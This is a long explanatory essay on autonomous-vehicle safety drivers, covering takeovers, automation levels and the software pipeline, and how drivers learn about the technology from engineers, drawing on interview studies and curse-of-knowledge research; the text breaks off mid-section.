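# What safety drivers of autonomous vehicles understand about the technology, and the limits of learning it from engineers on the job

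## What a safety driver does and what there is to know about the car

A safety driver sits in an autonomous vehicle under test, supervises it, and takes control when the driving system makes a mistake. For most of a trip, the car steers, brakes and accelerates without help while the safety driver watches both the road and the car. American accident investigators call this person the "vehicle operator". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV), which licenses tests in the state, uses the term "autonomous vehicle test driver" for someone in the driver's seat who monitors the surroundings, supervises the system and can take over at any time.

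Companies test unfinished software in ordinary traffic, so they need safety drivers, and regulators often require them. In California, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing takes at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinese law, at least up to 2022, required a human supervisor in every test on public roads, whatever the level of automation.

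By late 2026 companies had removed safety drivers in some cities and kept them in others. Uber and the robotaxi developer Motional said on 2 December that they were removing the safety drivers who had sat in their Las Vegas cars since March, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Since November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide has carried paying passengers in Abu Dhabi with nobody supervising from inside the car, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi launches fully driverless robotaxi service, starting with Yas Island* (2025). Nuro, which supplies the driving software for a robotaxi built by Lucid, began testing with an empty driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area on 24 November 2026, while its cars in Houston still had operators behind the wheel, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the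 driver’s seat empty* (2026). Five months earlier Nuro had used safety operators in both places, running nearly 100 vehicles around the clock, according to Uber, Nuro, and Lucid (2026).

### The work

Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China and describe their findings as the first empirical evidence on how these workers experience the job. Nearly everything known about that experience therefore comes from what drivers said about themselves and their employers.

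The 26 safety drivers said companies look for long driving experience, quick reactions and good habits at the wheel. Sixteen had driven for ride-hailing or other gig platforms, eight had driven taxis and three had driven trucks. They averaged 6.8 years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers. Twenty-four had no background in technology. New recruits trained for a few weeks to a few months, first on closed proving grounds and later on busy city streets, and then took exams on theory and practice. One driver said about half of his group failed.

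The safety driver works on the road alone or with one or more engineers in the car. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) records a joke among developers that you can tell a car is driverless because there are two people in the front. Drivers usually take a break after no more than an hour at the wheel. Depending on the company, they may also record data, help with debugging or look after the hardware. Employers judge the work by mileage, hours and above all accidents, and eight drivers said an accident could lead to punishment or dismissal. When the system broke a traffic law, the driver lost licence points.

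Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising took much more attention than driving. They had to keep judging the traffic as if they were driving, and constantly compare their judgement with what the car was doing. Tennant and Stilgoe, whose interviewees were mostly developers and researchers, also describe supervision as the harder task and say that most safety drivers in British tests are highly trained for that reason. People whose jobs depend on staying alert have reason to say that they do, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses.

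### The takeover

In a takeover, the safety driver brakes, accelerates or steers to take control from the system. In the cars that 23 of the 26 drivers worked with, any of these actions immediately shut down the automation.

A safety driver takes over first of all to prevent a crash. The car also records the takeover, and the development team later checks the record for defects. A takeover marks a moment when an experienced driver judged that the software was failing or about to fail, so it is one of the best signs the developers have of what needs fixing.

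These two uses conflict. A driver who brakes at the first sign of trouble keeps everyone safe but cuts the recording short before the fault is visible. One driver told Chu and colleagues that his company wanted its drivers to be less quick to take over, so that it could see how the car would react. Another driver's manager repeatedly told drivers to step in as soon as something felt wrong and never test the car's limits. By following their instructions, the two drivers would have produced quite different data in the same situation.

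Since 2014 California has required companies to report each year every time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern, which the state calls a "disengagement". The reports for December 2024 to November 2025 cover more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which adds that the department never meant them for comparing companies. The rules adopted in April 2026 replace this scheme with reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. California DMV explained the change by saying that companies were overreporting, filing routine deactivations that had no bearing on safety alongside takeovers that did. A count of disengagements cannot separate the two because they differ in why the driver acted.

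### Levels of automation, and who decides when to step in

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts vehicles into six levels. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a person drives and the car assists, for instance by keeping its lane. A Level 3 system drives under certain conditions, with a person there to take control. A Level 4 system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district in fair weather, and a Level 5 system would do it anywhere. For a car under test, the level is the one its makers are aiming for. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the new testing rules, counts a vehicle as an autonomous test vehicle if its makers designed it with the goal of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5. A "Level 4" prototype may still be far from operating reliably at that level.

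The car's behavior when it meets something it cannot handle is what matters to a safety driver. According to Chu and colleagues, a Level 3 system hands control to the driver. A Level 4 system puts itself into a state that its designers have defined as safe, for example by pulling over. It does this without asking the driver to take over, so a driver who wants control has to take it.

A Level 3 car can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected. If the software misses an obstacle altogether, the car will neither issue a request nor make a safe stop. The primary duty of drivers at both levels was therefore to judge continuously how risky the scene was and whether the car could deal with it, and to take over before the danger arrived.

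### A box on the road

How hard that judgement is depends on what the car's software does. Engineers commonly divide the software's work into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The California draft divides driving in much the same way, into detecting, recognising and classifying objects; planning manoeuvres; and steering, accelerating and braking.

The car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras take pictures, radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and lidar does something similar with laser pulses. Most developers use all three, though Tesla relies on cameras. The car may fail to detect the box at this stage, since one of the Chinese drivers said his company had warned that the radar often misses low objects. Many cars also carry a map of fixed features, accurate to centimetres, but it won't show a box that fell this morning. A map can also stop the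 car unnecessarily. A former employee of a self-driving company told Tennant and Stilgoe that the car stops if a windstorm has knocked a traffic light askew, because the light no longer matches the map.

Perception software then groups the raw measurements into objects, draws a "bounding box" around each one and labels it, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. The software might mistake the cardboard box for a harmless plastic bag or a vehicle, or fail to separate it from the road surface.

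Next the software predicts where everything will be over the following few seconds. The box should stay where it is, but a cyclist in front of it will probably swing out to get past. Correct labels aren't enough to make these predictions. One of Tennant and Stilgoe's interviewees pointed out that recognising a pedestrian is of limited use until the software can also tell someone about to step off the kerb from someone waiting for a bus. Wrong labels lead to wrong predictions, so if the software labels the box a vehicle, it may predict that the box is about to drive off.

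Planning uses the forecast to choose a manoeuvre, weighing safety against progress. The car could stop, slow down or steer round the box. It can choose badly even when every earlier stage has worked, for example by stopping suddenly with a van close behind. The Chinese drivers similarly complained that their companies' cautious software made the cars slow and quick to stop, which made other vehicles more likely to hit them from behind.

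The last step is control, which turns the plan into movement. GeekRadar explains that in the Lucid robotaxi, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration and the vehicle splits the braking between its electric drivetrain and its hydraulic brakes. On a wet road or with a faulty brake, the car may slow down less than requested.

A fault at any of the five stages can look the same from the driver's seat. The car keeps going towards the box.

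The five stages are also a simplification. Some developers train a single network to go from sensor data to driving commands, an approach called "end to end". Tennant and Stilgoe found in 2021 that few people with development experience went that far. More recently, Lautier uses the term for Nuro's system in *Uber, Lucid et Nuro vont retirer les opérateurs derrière leurs taxis autonomes*. The term covers a range of designs, but the closer a design is to a single network, the less sense it makes to ask which stage failed.

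### Three kinds of knowledge

A safety driver might know three kinds of things about the car. The first is how to operate it, including how to engage the system, how to take over, and what happens to the automation afterwards. The second is how the car will behave in a given scene, for instance that it tends to brake late for low obstacles. The third is why it behaves that way. Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's working idea of how a thing behaves and why, which the person uses to predict what it will do next. The second and third kinds of knowledge are both part of a driver's mental model of the car, and a driver can have a lot of one and little of the other.

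A safety driver has to know beforehand what the car is likely to do, because waiting to see whether it brakes takes too long. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, approaches a box in the road. If it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 32 metres to stop. A safety driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared (the rate California proposed as its threshold for a reportable braking event), travels 14 metres while reacting and 19 while braking. The driver therefore has to decide 33 metres before the box, when a car working properly would not yet have begun to slow down. With an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, the driver can wait until 26 metres before the box, a bit less than half a second after a working car would have started braking. Chu and colleagues write that safety drivers need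 precise mental models to predict the vehicle's behaviour.

People disagree about whether safety drivers also need to understand the technology behind the car. One driver said employers think it is enough for drivers to handle the car safely, and see little point in teaching them the technology. Another said the work requires some basic knowledge of algorithms and technical principles. Chu and colleagues agree with the second driver. They call it "paradoxical and worrying" that people who know so little about the technology must predict its behavior accurately, and they argue that this lack of knowledge can lead drivers to mispredict the car or blame the wrong part of it. Their argument is based on interviews, and they did not measure how accurately drivers predicted the car's behavior.

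The employers' position has some merit, since nobody reasons about radar echoes in the second before a takeover. The driver whose company had warned about low objects said that the warning was hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared, and that being startled once taught the lesson better. The company had correctly passed on the third kind of knowledge, but it did not turn into the second. There may also be times when nobody knows the reasons. One driver said that after a software update, the engineers themselves did not know what was causing the car's strange behaviour. Developers disagree about whether anyone needs to understand how a system works. A programmer told Tennant and Stilgoe that nobody should care how he had built his system so long as tests validated its performance, while a safety engineer rejected any system whose makers could only answer that a neural network had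 done it. Both were talking about how to approve a car for the road, however, and a car with a safety driver has not yet passed that test.

The objection about time is strong against using explanations in the moment of danger, but much weaker against using them earlier, when the driver is deciding which scenes to worry about. A driver who has only learned that the car brakes late for boxes may not expect it to do the same for a fallen tyre. A driver who knows that the radar misses low objects has reason to expect trouble with the tyre and to cover the brake. This seems to me the best case for the third kind of knowledge, but it depends on the explanation being right.

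Drivers want that kind of knowledge. One driver who spent every day with the car told Chu and colleagues about not knowing the logic behind its decisions and wanting to learn it.

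## How safety drivers learn about the technology from engineers

The safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed said they learned most of what they knew about the technology from engineers they worked with. Their employers taught them to operate and supervise the car, but most drivers said this training did not explain in much depth how the system works. They learned the rest informally, through work and conversation, with no syllabus, test or assigned teacher.

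### The interviews

Chu and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research in Beijing, interviewed their 26 drivers between March and July 2022. Two of the researchers first watched safety drivers at work, which helped them decide what to ask. Because of the pandemic, two researchers interviewed each driver by voice call, for about an hour, instead of in person. The interviews were semi-structured, so the researchers worked from a list of topics, including the driver's background, daily work and perceptions of the car, and followed up on the driver's answers.

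The researchers found drivers through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, and used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. They sought out women and people from different companies, and kept recruiting until new interviews added little. The 24 men and two women came from eight companies and had spent between six months and five and a half years in the job. Eleven had worked for more than one company, and nine no longer worked as safety drivers. This is a reasonable way to reach a small occupation whose members have reason to be guarded, but we can't use the answers to estimate what percentage of all Chinese safety drivers learn in a given way. Drivers who recommend each other may also work for the same company, with the same engineers.

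The drivers' schooling affects how much an engineer would have to explain. In their table, Chu and colleagues list two drivers with a middle-school education, 12 with high school, seven with junior college and five with a bachelor's degree, but their text says seven had a bachelor's degree. The table's figures add up to 26, so the seven in the text is probably a mistake, perhaps copied from the junior-college row. On either count, at least 19 drivers had no bachelor's degree.

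Three of the researchers transcribed the 29 hours of interview recordings. Two or three people then coded each transcript, labelling passages by topic, and the team grouped the labels into themes. This method, called thematic analysis, works well for identifying the kinds of experience people have but poorly for measuring how common each kind is. Chu and colleagues do count some answers. For instance, 21 drivers said that in a risky situation they would rather take control themselves, even if the car might be right. They give no count for the finding about engineers, which they illustrate with quotations from three drivers, P13, P15 and P17 (the paper identifies drivers only by number). "Most of their understanding" is also the drivers' own estimate, and people who have learned about the technology over several years may not remember where they learned each thing.

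### What the companies teach

The drivers' theoretical training typically covered basic knowledge about autonomous vehicles, rules of driving behaviour, how to control the car, what to look out for when supervising it, and what to do after an accident. A company might pass on technical facts such as the warning about radar and low objects. In practical training, a coach or a senior safety driver supervised the trainee. P21 said that at his company the senior driver also took responsibility if the trainee caused an accident, which must have given senior drivers a strong reason to teach caution.

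P15 had to pass three exams, and candidates who failed had to retrain or leave. According to Chu and colleagues, the exams focused on responsiveness and driving behaviour. A driver who reacts quickly and drives well can easily pass such exams while misunderstanding what the software does.

P15 said employers saw little point in teaching drivers the technology, partly because the company thought drivers were not much good at learning it. This is a driver's view of what managers think, and Chu and colleagues interviewed no managers. A manager might have mentioned commercial secrecy, or software that changes too fast for a course to keep up.

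Some drivers' accounts of their work are hard to reconcile with the claim that drivers can't learn the technology. P4, who said the work requires some knowledge of algorithms, guessed that his company preferred younger recruits for this reason, since people assume that older drivers learn more slowly. If he is right, the company presumably expects its drivers to learn something. Engineers at P13's company found it worthwhile to teach a driver to help with debugging.

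Companies elsewhere may do more. In a paper on managing fatigue, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, says it strongly emphasizes continued training and assessment for its "autonomous specialists", who oversee its cars under test. This is the company's own account, and given the paper's subject, the training may have more to do with staying alert than with understanding the software.

### In the car with an engineer

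The engineers who rode with the Chinese drivers had testing to do, which could include changing the program, checking data and looking for the cause of a fault. P13 described how the engineers came to teach the drivers while doing this work.

The engineer had more work than he could manage, so he taught P13 "some codes" so that P13 could help him tune the program. He also showed P13 how to query the database and fix some bugs. P13 then asked why certain things could be tuned in certain ways, and the engineer explained what the code stood for and what else it could do. Chu and colleagues do not explain what the "codes" were, and the quotation is presumably translated from Chinese, so the word could refer to commands, settings or short pieces of program.

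Suppose an engineer is adjusting how confident the car must be that an object is ahead before it brakes. The safety driver learns which setting to change and where to find the record of the last run. So far he has learned to use a tool, which he could do without understanding it. If he asks why the engineer doesn't make the car brake for everything, the engineer may explain that it would then stop for plastic bags and puffs of exhaust, and that a car behind might hit it. The driver then knows something about why the car behaves as it does, which he can use the next time he sees a cardboard box in the road.

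In P13's account, the engineer needed help and taught P13 enough to provide it. The engineer explained more afterwards because P13 asked. A driver who asked fewer questions could have done the same chores and learned only a few commands. The day's work also determined what P13 learned about. A driver who helps with braking for three weeks may learn a lot about braking and nothing about how the car predicts what a cyclist will do.

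Learning this way has advantages over a classroom. The engineer and the driver have the same car in front of them, and the driver can ask about something that happened five minutes ago. If the engineer changes a setting, the driver can see the effect on the next run. P12, who found the company's warning about low objects hard to use when one suddenly appeared, had received it without any of these advantages.

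Engineers also told drivers about software updates and fixes. P22 said that when the company released a new version of the software, the engineers usually gave only a rough idea of its characteristics. P7 described a remote debugging session in which an engineer told him that the car had been fixed and asked him to test it. It had not been fixed properly, and P7 nearly hit an obstacle. In both cases the driver had to find out on the road how accurate the engineers' information was, whereas P13's exchange with the engineer was much closer to a lesson.

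Chu and colleagues report that working with code and helping to fix minor faults made drivers feel less distant from the technology, less in awe of it and more curious. Some also became more ambitious. P21 said the engineers had taught him a lot. He felt able to do what they did and was thinking of becoming an engineer. But P15 said the engineers explained things only briefly, so drivers understood only "the superficial aspects".

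The difference between P15 and P21 is hard to interpret. The researchers withheld employers' names to protect the drivers, so the two may have worked for the same company or for companies with quite different habits. They may also have learned about the same amount and judged it differently. P21 may have become a capable junior technician, or may have seen only the part of an engineer's work that an engineer can hand to a helper. Testing what the two drivers knew would have helped settle this, but Chu and colleagues did not test anyone's knowledge. They also did not interview any engineers, so the study does not show what P13's engineer thought he was teaching, how much he simplified, or whether he thought of it as teaching.

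Drivers may have held back, especially about anything that would make them look careless. This is less of a concern for complaints about how little a company teaches, because several drivers made them even though a driver afraid of his employer would tend to leave them out. The nine drivers who had left their jobs had less to fear, but the paper does not compare their answers with those of the 17 still employed.

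### Who gets to learn

A driver who goes out alone has no engineer to ask. Even with an engineer in the car, some drivers may do little besides supervise the car, while others help with debugging.

Personal relations also affect how much drivers can learn. P17 made a point of getting on well with engineers who were willing to share what they knew, so that he could consult them later. He said that if the relationship was good, the engineer might ask for him to be "paired with the captain", which would give him more time to talk and learn. Chu and colleagues do not say who the captain is, but it could be the engineer in charge of the car or a senior member of the test team.

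This strategy makes sense for P17, but it is a strange way for a company to distribute knowledge about a vehicle that can kill people. Sociable and curious drivers will tend to end up with the engineers. Drivers who are shy, work solo shifts or ride with an engineer who doesn't like talking will learn less, though they may be supervising the same software on harder roads. The company may not know which drivers have learned less, since nobody records what engineers say in the car.

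P9's comment suggests what the job is like without such help: "You can't learn anything just by staring at this car every day." P9 had worked for two companies and felt "extinguished" after a long time in the job, while P21 was considering a career in engineering. We would expect this contrast if drivers learned mainly through contact with engineers, but it is weak evidence because the paper doesn't say how often either of them rode with an engineer, and people also lose interest in their jobs for other reasons.

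### What colleagues add

Safety drivers also learn from each other. P9 said the car had been an ice-breaker with colleagues when everything at the company was new. P11 said drivers often discussed common problems, such as faults in navigation and perception, and were willing to help each other. They shared guesses about the car and solutions to problems, which gave them a sense of accomplishment, according to Chu and colleagues.

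Other drivers are easier to approach than managers. P11 feared looking incompetent by asking the team's leader about simple problems, and often asked colleagues instead, but they didn't always know the answer. P23 usually kept guesses about faults to himself until he was certain, because he was not a professional engineer and might be wrong. Drivers therefore don't hear everything their colleagues think, including some of the guesses that would be most useful to discuss, since a driver who is already certain has less need of anyone else's opinion.

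Fellow drivers are probably better at describing what the car does than at explaining why. A driver who has been through the same junction fifty times can tell a newcomer that the car hesitates there and that the driver behind won't expect it. An engineer who seldom rides that route may not know this. But the experienced driver may know little more than the newcomer about why the car hesitates, unless an engineer has explained it to him. If one has, the newcomer gets the explanation second-hand, from someone who may have only partly understood it.

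Chu and colleagues' study doesn't show how much of drivers' technical knowledge comes from engineers and how much from other drivers. In the results, they name engineers as the main source of technical understanding. In the discussion, they give social media and "informal communication with colleagues" as examples of how drivers learn, and do not mention engineers separately. The two statements are compatible, because "colleagues" can include engineers as well as other drivers.

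### Operators outside China

Research on test operators in other countries has mostly looked at other questions. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) studied the eight people who supervise small automated buses in the Swedish city of Linköping. All eight were professional bus drivers and had taken a four-day course of theory and practice that the two manufacturers, EasyMile and Navya, designed and required. These operators therefore had teaching directly from the companies that built the vehicles, which the Chinese drivers said they lacked after their initial training, or at least did not mention. The course was short, however, and the study measured sleepiness, stress and where the operators looked, but not what they had understood.

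An operator may also learn without an engineer by watching the shuttle's display, which shows what the vehicle has detected around it. Operators spent about 5% of their time looking at the shuttle's interface, and Ahlström and colleagues point out that watching the display helps them foresee hard braking and slow the vehicle by hand first. A display like this could also help the driver approaching a box in the road work out why the car isn't slowing, which its movements alone don't show. If the box does not appear on the screen, the vehicle has probably failed to detect it, but if the box appears and the vehicle keeps going, the problem is more likely to be in how the software interpreted it. The operator has to look away from the road to check the display, and Ahlström and colleagues warn that he may then miss a hazard that the vehicle has also missed.

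Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed and interviewed shuttle attendants and remote monitoring staff in the United States, but do not say how many people they interviewed. They found that the remote staff could not always get diagnostic data from the shuttles, so people sent photographs through messaging platforms to help identify faults. Like P13's lessons, these exchanges arose from the work itself. An attendant who is told what caused a fault can learn something from the exchange, but much less if the reply is only an instruction to restart the shuttle. Fox and Martelaro do not report which was more common. They recommend that training cover the technology's limitations as well as how it works.

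The outsourcing company TaskUs has also interviewed people who work with autonomous vehicles in the field. In its summary, TaskUs reports that former professional drivers and security staff saw the job as a way to build technical skills, and that operators had to resolve incidents without immediate backup. Both findings resemble what the Chinese drivers said. But TaskUs has a commercial interest in this kind of work, and it does not report how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. The summary also contains almost nothing about how operators learn the technology, so the interviews by Chu and colleagues remain the main evidence on learning from engineers.

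### The case for learning at work

People in other technical jobs have learned a great deal informally, so this kind of learning isn't necessarily just a substitute for proper teaching that companies won't pay for. The best-known example is the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of photocopier repair technicians at Xerox, which he had begun by 1984. *Talking about Machines* (Orr, 2016; first published in 1996) describes how the technicians talk about their work and argues that this talk is instrumental in their success.

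According to an account published by Books in Progress, Orr's technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussion. The most instructive part was what he called "war stories", in which a technician told the others how he had solved a bewildering fault. The listeners heard what the machine did, which causes the technician suspected first, why they were wrong, and what finally worked. Technicians can also tell each other about recent faults that the writers of a manual did not think of.

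The safety drivers' preferences fit this picture well. Chu and colleagues found that they preferred practice to theory, trial and error to a smooth process, visible things to abstract ones, and interacting with colleagues to being taught lessons. P11's discussions of navigation and perception problems closely resemble the technicians' conversations. On this view, a company that wants drivers to understand the car should give them more time with engineers and with each other, and should not expect much from more lectures.

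Unlike copier technicians, safety drivers usually can't test their explanations of a fault by repairing it. If a technician's theory is wrong, the copier will probably go on jamming, and he has to think again. By the time he tells the others about it, he has some evidence that his explanation is right. A safety driver usually takes over, the car records it, and a development team somewhere else looks for the defect. P24 described the satisfaction of reporting a problem and finding it resolved a few days later. The driver then knows that someone has changed something, but not what was wrong. He can give his colleagues an excellent description of what the car did, but he has to guess at the cause.

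Orr's technicians swapped stories with others who did the same job and could object that they had already tried something and it hadn't worked. When an engineer explains the planning software to a safety driver, only the engineer has worked on it. The driver can ask for more detail but has few ways to notice that the engineer has left something out. Drivers can talk to each other as equals, as the technicians did, but they have no access to most of the machine.

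The research methods differ too. Orr's book is an ethnography whose stories show technicians dealing with customers, copiers and each other. Chu and colleagues watched drivers at work before interviewing them, but their account of the conversations with engineers relies only on what the drivers remembered. An observer in the back seat could have written down the engineer's explanation and later asked the driver to repeat it.

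*Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (Geiger, 2008) explains that Orr saw the technician's job as maintaining a "triangular relationship" between technicians, their customers and the copiers, not just looking after the machines. The customer uses the copier every day, knows how it normally runs, and calls the technician when something goes wrong. Most safety drivers are in much the same position as the customer, except that their machine is a heavy, moving vehicle. P13, who could query the database and fix some of the bugs, had begun to do the technician's part of the work.

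## Why engineers' explanations reach the driver incomplete

Even in an exchange as good as P13's, the engineer can leave out something important without either person noticing, because he assumes he has said enough.

Engineers' explanations can be incomplete for four main reasons. Engineers tell drivers only what the day's test requires, they misjudge what a beginner needs to hear, drivers keep questions to themselves, and often the engineers don't know the answer.

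### Explanations cut to fit the test

What an engineer in a test car tells the driver usually depends on the engineer's task that day. To stop the car from braking for plastic bags, for instance, he might raise the confidence threshold for braking from 60% to 80%. He tells the driver that the car should now brake less for rubbish and asks him to say so if it doesn't.

That is all the test requires. The driver may reasonably conclude that the engineers have solved the problem with rubbish. But the new setting applies to every object, so the car will also keep going towards a solid box if the software is only 70% sure the box is there. The engineer knows this and would probably say so if asked.

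Chu and colleagues write that what drivers learned from engineers could be incomplete, and that engineers "were not always concerned" with how much the drivers had mastered or whether they had it right. They support this with P15's remark about brief explanations and superficial understanding. The remark shows that P15 found the explanations too short, but not whether the engineers checked what P15 had understood. The claim that engineers did not always check is the researchers' own summary of the interviews, and it implies that some engineers did.

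The engineer could check the driver's understanding in a few seconds by asking what the car will do if it meets a cardboard box. If the driver answered "stop, as before", the engineer would know the explanation had been misunderstood. Asking "is that clear?" would not reveal the mistake, because the driver thinks the explanation is clear. The company's exams are also unlikely to catch it, and drivers said their employers paid less attention to how accurately they understood the car after the novice period.

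An engineer could defend the short explanation on safety grounds, because explaining confidence thresholds in detail would distract the driver from the road. A driver who heard about every change in a new version would also forget most of them, so someone has to choose what to mention, and the engineer knows the software best.

This is a good reason for the engineer to say little while the car is moving, but it doesn't explain why they can't say more during a break. The engineer also chooses what to mention based on what matters to the test, whereas the driver needs to know what might hurt someone. A side effect that is irrelevant to an experiment on plastic bags may be the most important thing for the driver to know that day.

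### How experts misjudge beginners

An engineer who wants to teach well still has to guess what the driver already knows. Psychologists have found that knowing a subject makes this guess harder, an effect they call the "curse of knowledge". People who know an answer tend to overestimate how many others know it too.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tested how the effect develops as people learn. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other participants would know it without having studied it. They then went through the same questions twice more. To measure the questions' difficulty, the researchers used earlier answers from 100 people in the same pool, who had received no feedback. On average, 44% of them answered a question correctly,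 ranging from 2% on the hardest question to 89% on the easiest.

The students learned the answers, as expected, but became worse at judging what other people knew. By the third round, their average estimates were further from the truth than in the first, and they were less able to tell which questions other people would find easier. Both declines were fairly small (Cohen's d of 0.28 and 0.34, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium).

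The second decline may matter more for teaching, because a teacher who can't tell the hard parts from the easy ones will spend time on the wrong things. If the teacher only overestimates everybody by the same amount, slowing down throughout can help.

Tullis and Feder also looked at why the estimates got worse. In the first round, a student can judge a question's difficulty by whether he could answer it and how long he took, since others would probably struggle where he did. By the third round he answers nearly everything quickly, so his own experience is little help in judging which questions are hard. As these clues became less useful, the students relied on them less, and in a further experiment, reducing people's reliance on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of good clues about what other people know.

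An engineer who has worked with lidar for eight years may once have found it strange that the car can register an object and still not treat it as an obstacle. Now it seems obvious to him, and nothing reminds him that the driver may never have thought of it.

Telling an engineer to be careful probably won't help much. Tullis and Feder cite earlier work in which people still showed the same bias after being explicitly warned about it, after being told to take the other person's perspective, and, in accounting decisions, when they stood to gain by ignoring what they knew. They also cite several studies in which teachers overestimated what their students knew, so teaching experience does not reliably remove the bias.

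According to OpenSesame, a training vendor, the researcher Pamela Hinds asked people for a 1999 paper to predict how long beginners would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. People with more expertise underestimated the time more. OpenSesame has a commercial interest in this finding, but the finding agrees with the rest of the research. For a test team, it would mean that the person who knows the software best is the most likely to think two minutes is enough to explain it.

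*Bothered by Abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001) compared how experts and beginners taught novices to wire an electronic circuit. In the first study, the experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. In the second, novices taught by beginners did the task better than novices taught by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions.

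The novices then did a different task in the same field, and those taught by experts performed better. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the abstract ideas that had made the experts' instructions harder to use helped the novices apply what they had learned to the new task.

The best reply to the claim that engineers make poor teachers is that their explanations, though harder to use at first, can help a safety driver in more situations. An experienced driver might tell a new one to cover the brake at a certain junction when there is a lorry on the left, and the new driver can use that advice the same afternoon. An engineer might say instead that the software drops an object from its calculations if the sensors fail to detect it for more than two seconds. The new driver has to work out where this matters, but can then apply it to parked buses, hedges and every other junction in the city.

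Safety drivers meet new scenes all the time, so knowledge that carries over from one scene to another is very useful to them. The results of Hinds and colleagues suggest that drivers would benefit from hearing from both kinds of teacher. They also suggest being cautious about judging explanations by how much people like them, because the novices complained more about the experts' instructions even though those instructions helped them more on the second task. P15 may have learned more from the engineers' short explanations than P15 thought.

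We can't be sure how far the experiments apply to test cars. Trivia questions and wiring diagrams have fixed answers, but a driver's task changes with the traffic and the software, and he may not find out for weeks whether he has understood an explanation. Unlike the students in the trivia experiment, an engineer sits next to the driver and can see him hesitate and hear what he asks.

The curse of knowledge found in the experiments should make engineers overestimate what drivers know, but in the interviews P15 believed the company underestimated them. An engineer who makes either mistake may leave a step out of an explanation, because he thinks the driver already knows it or because he thinks the driver wouldn't follow it. Chu and colleagues' interviews give some support to the second reason, at least for employers, but no direct support to the first.

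The engineers' training may not prepare them for either problem. In *Human factors in developing automated vehicles*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and Bärgman (2023) interviewed ten experts from industry and two from universities about human factors, the study of what people can and can't do when they work with machines. They describe a typical engineer of automated vehicles as having a background in software, electrical or mechanical engineering and none in human factors. They write that it is still an open question how such engineers become aware of human factors in their daily work.

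Pir Muhammad and colleagues studied how to design cars rather than how to teach the people who test them, and a software engineer may teach well without having heard of human factors. But human factors covers questions such as whether users understand what the car can do and whether they rely on it too much. If engineers have trouble getting this knowledge even for product design, they probably get little of it for their conversations with safety drivers.

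### The questions drivers don't ask

The driver could make up for much of this by asking questions. If Tullis and Feder are right that experts lack clues about what others know, a driver's questions and wrong guesses provide those clues. For example, a driver who wrongly says the radar must be dirty shows the engineer which part of the explanation to start with.

Some drivers don't provide these clues. Chu and colleagues report that some held back opinions because they knew little about the technology and feared that others would reject or ridicule what they said. For example, P11 feared looking incompetent in front of the team leader, and P23 kept guesses private until certain.

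P23's rule of speaking only when certain is a high standard, because engineers looking for a fault also usually start from a guess and rule out one cause after another. A driver who follows it will mostly report guesses that are right or that he has stopped questioning. The engineer then never hears the wrong guesses he could have corrected.

The drivers' position at work gives them reasons to be careful about asking questions. P5 said that anyone who can drive can be a safety driver, that nothing about the job was irreplaceable, and that a layoff might come one day. P18 called the job transitional and said it might disappear as the technology improved. P10 expected companies to gradually push out older drivers. People who think they are easy to replace may not want to draw attention to what they don't know. Drivers said they felt neglected when nobody responded to the problems they reported,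 which can also discourage questions.

Neither P11 nor P23 was talking specifically about engineers, which weakens this evidence. P11 worried about the leader, and P23 spoke only of sharing guesses with "others". A driver may well find it easier to ask a stupid question of an engineer in the next seat than of the manager who decides on his contract. Chu and colleagues also don't say how many drivers held back.

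Other drivers, including P13 and P17, readily questioned engineers. Chu and colleagues found that contact with engineers raised drivers' confidence, so reluctance to ask questions may fade as a driver and an engineer get to know each other. Confident drivers may also be more likely to approach engineers, while drivers like P23 never have enough contact to gain confidence. Interviews at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

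It is also sensible for drivers to hold back some of their ideas. An engineer who hears many theories about every sudden stop will soon stop listening, and, as P23 said, a driver's idea may be wrong. These are reasons to be brief or to choose a good moment, but they don't justify saying nothing about a suspected fault in a car that the driver will take out again the next day.

An engineer may also assume that a driver who nods and asks nothing has understood. The engineer will then explain even less next time, and the driver will find it harder to admit that he didn't follow the first explanation.

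### What the engineers don't know

Companies test cars on the road because they don't yet know how the software will behave there. Engineers therefore can't yet answer some of the drivers' questions, and hope to learn the answers from the test.

Drivers described several cases in which the engineers themselves didn't know enough about the car's malfunctions. P22's engineers had a rough idea of a new version but didn't know when the car might malfunction. P14's engineers couldn't explain malfunctions that had already started, and the drivers felt very unsafe. P7's engineer believed the car was fixed and told P7 so, but it wasn't.

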